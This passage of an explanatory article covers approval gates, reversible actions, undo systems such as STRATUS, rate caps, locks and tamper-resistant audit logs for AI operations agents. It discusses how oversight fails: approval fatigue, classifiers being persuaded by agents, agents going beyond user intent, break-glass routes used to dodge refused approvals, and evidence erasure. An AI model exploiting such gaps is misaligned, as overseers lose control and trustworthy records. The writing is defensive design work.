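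| Damage from one error | Average extra damage per action | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | Act at once |
| $60,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | Neither |
| $2 million | $100,000 | $3,000 | Wait for approval |

An agent that is equally likely to err on either action should therefore restart a web server unattended but wait for a person's approval before it deletes a database. A team can apply the rule to each class of action instead of choosing one autonomy level for the whole agent.

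Faster approval is also worthwhile for less costly errors. *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) describes a system in which a colleague reviews a proposed command in about a minute. At $200 a minute, that wait would cost $200, and approval would be worthwhile for any error that costs more than $4,000. A team that wants to save time might try to shorten the wait before giving an agent more freedom.

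Approval reduces the probability of a harmful action by Δp, which is smaller than the agent's error rate because reviewers miss some errors. If the agent makes five harmful errors per hundred actions and the reviewer catches three of them, Δp is 3 percentage points. Reviewers also refuse some good fixes, which is another drawback of requiring approval.

### Why rare damage weakens the rule

D is an average, and a few very expensive errors can account for most of it. In the first row of the table, the average error costs $20,000 and the agent should act at once. If one error in a thousand also destroyed the only good backup, at a cost of $50 million, the average extra damage per action would rise from $1,000 to about $3,500. That is more than the cost of waiting, so the agent should ask. If only one error in ten thousand destroyed the backup, the average extra damage would be about $1,250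 per action and the agent should act.

Hardly any operator could tell these two cases apart. After 10,000 unattended actions, the agent would have made about 500 errors. Even at the higher rate, there would be a 61% chance that none of them had destroyed the backup. The team would have a long record that looked reassuring, but they couldn't use it to determine the rate on which their decision depends.

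Past errors may also be a poor guide to future ones. An agent that misreads a fault may apply the same wrong fix to forty hosts, and an attacker who plants misleading telemetry will aim for the most damaging action available. The average loss is the wrong measure for a company that one loss could put out of business.

The rule therefore works best where a team can cap the damage. Restarting one of several identical web servers can't do much harm, even if the agent is often wrong. It is safer to require approval for deleting data, changing permissions or acting on many hosts at once, whatever the estimated average.

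### What the approver needs to see

An engineer who receives the message "Free space on D?" can't judge whether the agent has chosen the right files. For the clean-up on D, a useful request might look like this:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Target | Host D, production database server |
| Exact command | Delete three named log files in /srv/archive |
| Suspected cause | Archived logs have filled the disk |
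| Evidence | D's own disk reading, the sizes and dates of the files, D's error messages |
| Missing evidence | No record of whether anyone still needs these files |
| Expected effect | Frees 12 GB, according to a dry run |
| Validity | One use, until 14:10 |

The row for missing evidence follows a suggestion in *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents* (Meesala, 2026). Meesala, an engineer who built such an agent and tested it on simulated failures, includes it to keep the agent from appearing more certain than it should. If there is too little evidence to support any change, he wants the agent to hand over the incident without proposing one.

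The agent's own explanation should come after these facts, or at least be clearly separate from them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic uses a second language model, called a classifier, to approve or block a coding agent's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also hides the output of the agent's tools, and in Anthropic's tests the classifier did worse when it could see both. An engineer can be persuaded too, but needs more background than the classifier gets. The evidence on D's disk should therefore come directly from D, through software that the agent can't edit.

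Approval should cover only the command shown to the reviewer. In the system that Beekley and Bird describe, a reviewer sees the command and the reason for it, and approval lets the requester run that command once. If the agent on O later needs to delete a fourth file, it has to request approval again. The approval should also expire, because the state of D can change after the engineer approves the command.

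Results from Incident-Arena support this narrow kind of approval. Fu and colleagues counted 1,638 trials in which the agent took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% passed. In 329 of the failures, the agent broke a safety condition, most often by choosing another unsafe time for a maintenance window or by raising a connection limit too far after already correcting it. That increase would have fallen within an approval to "fix the database connections" but outside an approval for a specific limit.

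Whoever requests a remediation must not approve it. This rules out the agent, and it should also rule out the engineer who gave it the job. The weakness of Kiro's default request for authorisation was that this engineer could approve it. Azure's Review mode doesn't guarantee a second opinion, because its administrators can both request and approve actions. Attackers may also target the approval step, for example by making a harmful command look harmless on the approver's screen.

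### Two people for severe actions

For actions that could destroy data or affect many hosts, a team can require two approvals. If each reviewer independently missed 30% of harmful requests, only 9% would get past both. This benefit depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. Two engineers who read the same misleading summary may make the same mistake, and the second may check less carefully because the first has already approved. It would help if one of them knew the affected system and checked the evidence on the host itself.

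Two approvers are hard to find at 3 a.m., and the approval system may itself be down. Google's engineers therefore have an emergency route, which they call "break-glass". According to Beekley and Bird, an engineer should use it only if all of the following are true:

- The incident needs an immediate change.
- The normal tools can't make the change or aren't working.
- The peer-approval system isn't available.
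- The engineer is someone who should have access to the system in question.

Google logs each use, and another team then asks the engineer to justify it. Engineers also practise the procedure regularly so they can carry it out under pressure. An AI agent should not have access to this route, because the agent could use it to get around a slow or refused approval.

### Approval fatigue

Arguments against routine approval include delay and approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop reading them. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic and cover its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

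A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

| | Share of dangerous commands blocked |
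|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Anthropic's classifier, on the same commands | 89% |

This is strong evidence that people can overlook an obvious danger in a stream of routine prompts, but weaker evidence about on-call engineers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own systems were at risk, and an engineer who gets two requests a night may read both. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if customers interrupt it less.

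Under the decision rule, inattentive approval isn't worth the wait for small risks. If an agent makes five harmful errors per hundred actions and the approver catches 13.6% of them, approval prevents 0.68 errors per hundred actions. At $20,000 an error, that saves an average of $136 per action, far less than the $3,000 cost of waiting. At $2 million an error, it saves $13,600 per action, so even inattentive approval would be worth the wait, though most of the harmful actions would still go ahead. Adding a second approver would still let most dangerous requests through, because two people who each missed 86.4% of them would both miss about 75%, even if they decided independently.

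Frequent prompts also lead people to switch approval off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks disabled. Requiring approval for everything may therefore give a team less control than requiring it rarely.

### Asking less often

The usual response is to send people fewer requests and choose them by risk. Google's gateway, for example, holds only elevated-risk actions for approval. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block actions, and goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, 1,000 harmless actions would trigger about four false alarms, while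 full manual approval would require 1,000 prompts.

Fewer prompts should help, since the testers did better early in a session. But even then they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. The kind of request may matter more. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some probably just wanted a different feature or a simpler design, but the gap suggests that users read plans more closely. So one request that shows the whole clean-up on D may get more attention than a separate prompt for each file.

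Screening also carries a risk, because nobody reviews a dangerous action that the screen lets through. In Anthropic's test, an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

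Opinions differ on whether approval should eventually disappear. Meesala calls it a permanent part of the architecture. Google treats level 2 partly as a short stage for building trust and partly as a fallback when a safety check fails. Under the decision rule, each is right about some actions. Restarting one of W's spare copies may never have needed an approver, while deleting D's last backup should need one even after years without an error.

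For frequent, low-risk repairs, people can approve a policy in advance rather than review each repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect line-by-line review of AI-written code to tire reviewers into approving everything, so they recommend that engineers review designs and policies instead. An operations team could likewise decide which archived logs on D an agent may delete, how many at a time and under what conditions. Engineers could test that rule on old incidents without time pressure, and the agent would then need approval only for deletions outside it.

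## Can a wrong remediation be stopped or undone?

Some wrong remediations will get past the automatic checks and the person who approves them. The operations team can then limit the harm by stopping the change before it reaches more hosts, or by undoing it. Whether a change can be undone depends on the action and on what the software saved beforehand.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

| Class | Example | What undo needs | What undo doesn't restore |
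|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Move W's traffic to a spare server | A command to move it back | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Reversible with preparation | Edit D's configuration after saving a copy | The saved copy and permission to restore it | Whatever D did under the wrong settings |
| Irreversible | Delete D's only backup, or send D's password to an outsider | Nothing helps | The backup, or the secrecy of the password |

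Reversibility is partly a matter of degree, and *POLAR* (2026) scores each action instead of classing it as reversible or irreversible. Even a fully reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. For example, if the spare server can't handle W's traffic, visitors see errors until the agent moves the traffic back.

Some changes can be undone only if the agent prepares the undo step before making them. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a system that enforces this. If an agent's plan drains traffic from a service, the plan must also contain the step that restores that traffic. The system blocks irreversible actions unless an operator separately authorises them.

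*Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that flags such as "reversible" on today's tools don't specify which action reverses a change, who may carry it out, what it would cost or how long it remains possible. An agent that may delete a file from D might not have permission to restore it. If D's backups expire after a week, the deletion can be reversed only within that week.

Nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. If the agent posts D's password in a public ticket, the team can delete the ticket, but somebody may already have copied the password. The best remedy is what engineers call compensation, a new action that offsets the first one. Here the team would change the password and update it on W and every other host that uses it.

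### Delayed deletion

Software can make many deletions reversible by hiding the data first and erasing it later. Railway, for example, now keeps deleted data hidden for 48 hours before erasing it. On D, however, moving old files to another directory on the same disk would free no space. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a remediation agent that moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, which would free space on D if the volume were on a different disk.

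The delay has to be longer than the time people take to notice the loss. A missing customer table causes errors within seconds, but a missing backup may go unnoticed for months. The agent's credential also must not allow it to empty the backup volume early, or the agent could bypass the delay when that volume fills up too.

### Undo across several hosts

Restoring a saved copy works well on a host that nothing else uses. Suppose instead that at 14:00 the agent saves a copy of D's data, changes D's order format, and updates W to use it. At 14:20 an engineer discovers that the new format drops customers' delivery instructions. By then W has written 300 new orders to D.

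If the engineer restores the saved copy, D loses the 300 orders. If she returns only W to its old version, W can't read the new format. Instead, she has to stop W from taking orders, export the new ones, restore D, return W to its old version and convert the 300 orders back. Their delivery instructions are lost unless W kept them somewhere else. For the same reason, GitHub couldn't simply switch back after its mistaken failover.

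Remediation across hosts usually can't hide half-finished work the way a transaction within one database can. In Bindschaedler's system, each action takes effect immediately, and other software can see it and react to it. The system keeps a journal of its progress so that it can finish or reverse a half-completed plan after a crash. If a compensating step (one that undoes an earlier action) fails, the system alerts a person and doesn't try to undo that step.

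The agent's knowledge needs correcting too. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent has gathered from the changes it has made to the world, and notes that they roll back differently. After an undo, the agent might still assume that D uses the new format. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of language models whose servers kept internal data from an abandoned attempt. In 25 of 63 cases, this leftover data changed a later decision, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the model's input.

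### STRATUS

STRATUS, developed mainly at the University of Illinois and IBM, uses undo to let an agent try several fixes. It repairs services that run on Kubernetes, and it divides the work among four agents:

1. A detection agent reads telemetry and notices the fault.
2. A diagnosis agent looks for the cause. Neither of these two agents can change anything.
3. A mitigation agent takes a lock that keeps STRATUS's other agents from making changes. It records the current state and runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
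4. STRATUS compares the severity of the fault before and after the plan. If the plan made things worse, an undo agent restores the recorded state.
5. STRATUS checks whether the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and all components are healthy. If any check fails, it tries another plan, up to a limit of nine retries.

The severity of a state is a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

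If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite. STRATUS keeps a change only if

severity after ≤ severity before

Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression. In their example, an upgrade shuts down a service, patches it and restarts it. The severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. When the patch is faulty, the severity ends at 30, and STRATUS undoes the change, which returns the severity to 15.

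STRATUS allows only commands that it can reverse. Before each change, it saves the current state of the affected object on a stack. The undo agent restores these states mechanically, from newest to oldest. This suits Kubernetes, where restoring the old declaration restores much of the old system.

### How well STRATUS worked

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into live test systems. They compared it with the agents that come with each benchmark. (The figures for ITBench's agent come from that benchmark's own paper.)

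| Agent and model | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, GPT-4o | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Benchmark's agent, GPT-4o | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS, Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| Benchmark's agent, Llama 3.3 | 15.4% | 5.7% |

They also removed parts of STRATUS to find out what undo contributed:

| Version, all with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
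| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Retries with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

Undo made a large difference on AIOpsLab. Without it, each new attempt started with the damage left by the last one, and retrying solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Undo made no difference on ITBench, because restarting the affected programs was enough in eight of the nine problems STRATUS solved there, which left little damage to undo.

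The evidence that undo helps repair more faults therefore comes from 13 problems and an old model. The results also depended heavily on temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 cut the success rate on AIOpsLab from 69.2% to 51.3%, with undo still in place.

Retrying also took time. STRATUS with GPT-4o spent an average of 13.5 minutes on an AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four minutes for the benchmark's own agent. Users of a real service would have seen errors throughout that time, and possibly worse ones during failed attempts. The no-regression rule compares only the start and end of each plan, so it allows a plan to cause a complete outage in between.

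### When the no-regression rule fails

Chen and colleagues prove that once a plan or an undo is complete, severity is no higher than it was at the start. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly, but neither assumption is certain to hold outside a test system.

STRATUS's lock restricts only its own agents, so an engineer or a deployment script can still change the system. A new fault can also appear at any time. Suppose a good fix lowers the severity from 15 to 9, but an unrelated fault adds 8 before STRATUS measures again. The severity is then 17, so STRATUS undoes the fix. Likewise, an unrelated recovery could lead STRATUS to keep a bad fix. If an engineer has edited the same object in the meantime, the undo may also erase her edit.

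*SRE-Marathon* creates such conditions by injecting new faults while the agent is still working on earlier ones. In SREGym's tests, brief disturbances lowered STRATUS's repair rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but hardly affected Claude Code's. This fits the worry about the severity score, though SREGym didn't test whether the score caused the drop.

It is also hard to guarantee that a remediation can be undone exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a recorded state may not recover an application's own data or reverse effects on outside systems, and that their filter may miss some destructive commands. Kubernetes can restore the declaration for D's database, but this doesn't bring back deleted rows.

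The severity score is another weakness because it counts only visible trouble. If the filter missed a command that deleted D's only good backup, STRATUS would keep the change. The limit of 20 commands wouldn't help either, since the PocketOS agent did its damage with a single command.

Few researchers have studied these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that the evidence for rollback and related practices in agents comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

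### Allowing only reversible actions

An operations team can avoid part of the problem by letting an agent act alone only when the action is reversible. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) propose this in *SENTINEL-RL* for security teams tracking an intruder from host to host. A model trained by trial and error decides how to investigate, and a language model explains the recommendation to a human analyst.

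The design sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Collect logs | Software |
| Reversible | Quarantine a mailbox | Software, after a second language model has checked the evidence |
| High-stakes or irreversible | Disconnect a host | A person |

For every action, the agent must also write an undo script that an analyst can run with one click. Before acting, Sentinel-RL tests the action on a simulated copy of the network to check, for example, whether isolating a host would cut off the only DNS server. This test could show that isolating D would break W, but, like a dry run, it could miss that a file on D is the only backup.

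These are claims about the design, and the published tests cover other parts of the system. On eight days of recorded network activity, Sentinel-RL found 87% of the events in a staged break-in, and 91% of the events it flagged were part of the break-in. The median time from suspicious activity to a written recommendation was 6.3 seconds. Vallabhaneni and colleagues say this time includes human approval, but their breakdown of it has no step for a person.

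The tested model could choose only among four kinds of query and a final verdict, none of which changes a host, so the results don't show whether the reversal scripts work or whether the rehearsals predict real damage. The paper is also inconsistent about the middle tier. One passage allows reversible actions to run automatically, but others require a person's approval for any change to infrastructure.

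Bindschaedler tested a comparable restriction on real changes. The agent could request only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service, limiting its traffic or restoring an earlier configuration. A separate program checked each request against a list of services the agent was allowed to act on. An action counted as harmful if it worsened response times or error rates by more than 10% for over 30 seconds.

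| Agent | Incidents | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted commands | 30 | 90% |
| Seven actions only | 30 | 0% |
| Seven actions and a reviewing model | 50 | 0% |

This is good evidence that restricting agents to a short list of recoverable actions prevents harm. With so few incidents, the true rates of harm for the restricted agents could still be as high as 12% and 7%. The experiment used one small demonstration application with light traffic, and it can't separate the benefit of reversibility from that of the limits on scope. Because the restricted agents did no measurable harm, it also provides little evidence of how well undo would work after a serious mistake.

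### Limits during execution

When a team has to change many hosts, it can do so slowly enough to stop partway. The usual first step is to change one host and watch it. That host should be typical and busy, since one with no traffic may look healthy even if the agent has broken it. Bilal and colleagues want such trials to have rollback triggers, which are conditions that trigger an automatic reversal of the change.

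A cap limits how quickly a wrong change spreads. Suppose an agent tries to apply a wrong setting to 40 web servers, and a cap allows it to change two at the start of each hour. Without the cap, it could change all 40 within minutes.

| When someone notices the fault | Servers changed | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 minutes | 2 | 5% |
| After 3.5 hours | 8 | 20% |
| After 12.5 hours | 26 | 65% |
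| After 19.5 hours | 40 | 100% |

The cap gives people time but doesn't detect anything. It also delays good changes, so an urgent security fix would take 19 hours to reach the last server. A team might set a higher cap for such fixes and require approval to use it.

The cap has to apply to the whole group of servers, whoever makes the change. If three agents could each change two servers an hour, the group could lose six an hour. The program that enforces the cap must also be outside the agents' control. A cap doesn't protect a host like D, where one wrong change is enough to cause the harm.

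Counting changed hosts can also understate the damage. In Bindschaedler's analysis of records from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177. His system therefore restarts at most five services at once and first moves traffic away from heavily used ones.

Unlike the cap, an automatic halt can detect that a change has gone wrong. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a controller that saves the system's state before a risky change, watches the service for some seconds afterwards and restores the saved state if the service gets worse. This catches a server that crashes at once, but not one that slowly runs out of memory. The two-per-hour cap helps with slower faults because the software can recheck every changed server before changing the next two.

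Comparing the changed servers with the unchanged ones helps show whether the change caused a problem. If two changed servers fail while the other 38 are fine, the change is probably the cause. If all 40 get worse together, something else, such as a fault on D, is more likely. STRATUS's before-and-after score can't be used to tell these cases apart.

Locks prevent two programs from changing the same thing at once. Bindschaedler's system can lock a single service, a group of services or the whole cluster, and it lets plans that touch different services run in parallel. Programs always take locks in the same order. Otherwise, two programs could each hold a lock the other needs, and neither would ever finish. The system also rechecks a plan's assumptions before committing it, in case something has changed.

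A lock works only if everything that can change the host respects it, including backup scripts and engineers. It also needs an expiry time, so that a crashed agent doesn't block D forever. D must reject commands from an agent whose lock has expired. Otherwise, a slow agent could overwrite newer work, as the slow Enactor did at AWS.

### Records of who changed D

To undo a change on D, or prevent the next one, an investigator has to find out what caused it. The evidence is spread over several systems:

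| Question | What the record must contain | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The exact command, the files, the time and the result | D |
| Which program asked? | The agent's identity and the ID of its token | D or the controller |
| On whose authority? | The engineer or standing rule, the approval ID and how often the agent has used it | The approval system |
| What led to the request? | The incident, and the source and fingerprint of each text the agent read | The software around the model |
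| What was there before? | The ID of the saved copy | The backup system |
| Did anyone undo it? | What they restored and what they could not | The undo software |

Every record should carry the same request ID, because clocks on different hosts may disagree. Shah and Kathrotia warn that without a count of how often an approval has been used, an agent that undoes a change and tries again could act several times on one approval.

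An investigator can use the sources of the text to trace a bad deletion on D back to a visitor's request to W. Shah and Kathrotia tested how much such detail helps, using 120 runs, each with a planted fault. A log of the agent's tool calls alone was enough to identify the step that caused the failure in 16.7% of runs, and their full records were enough in 98.3%. Removing the links between each text and its source from the full records lowered the figure to 48.3%. They chose faults of the kinds their records were designed to capture, so real incidents may be harder to trace. The records are small, at about half a kilobyte each.

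The agent must not be able to edit these records. An attacker who misled the agent could have it erase the evidence, and the agent could also erase it by mistake, since old logs are an obvious choice for deletion when D's disk is full. Evidence can also be lost if an engineer undoes a change by restoring D's whole disk to its state at 14:00, because this removes every later log entry on that disk. D should therefore send its entries straight to another host that lets D add records but not change or delete them.

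The software around the model should write the agent's log entries, because the model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole store could still rewrite it undetected by recalculating every fingerprint, unless another system keeps a copy of the latest one. An action that bypassed the surrounding software, such as a login by a scheduled job, would appear only in D's own log.
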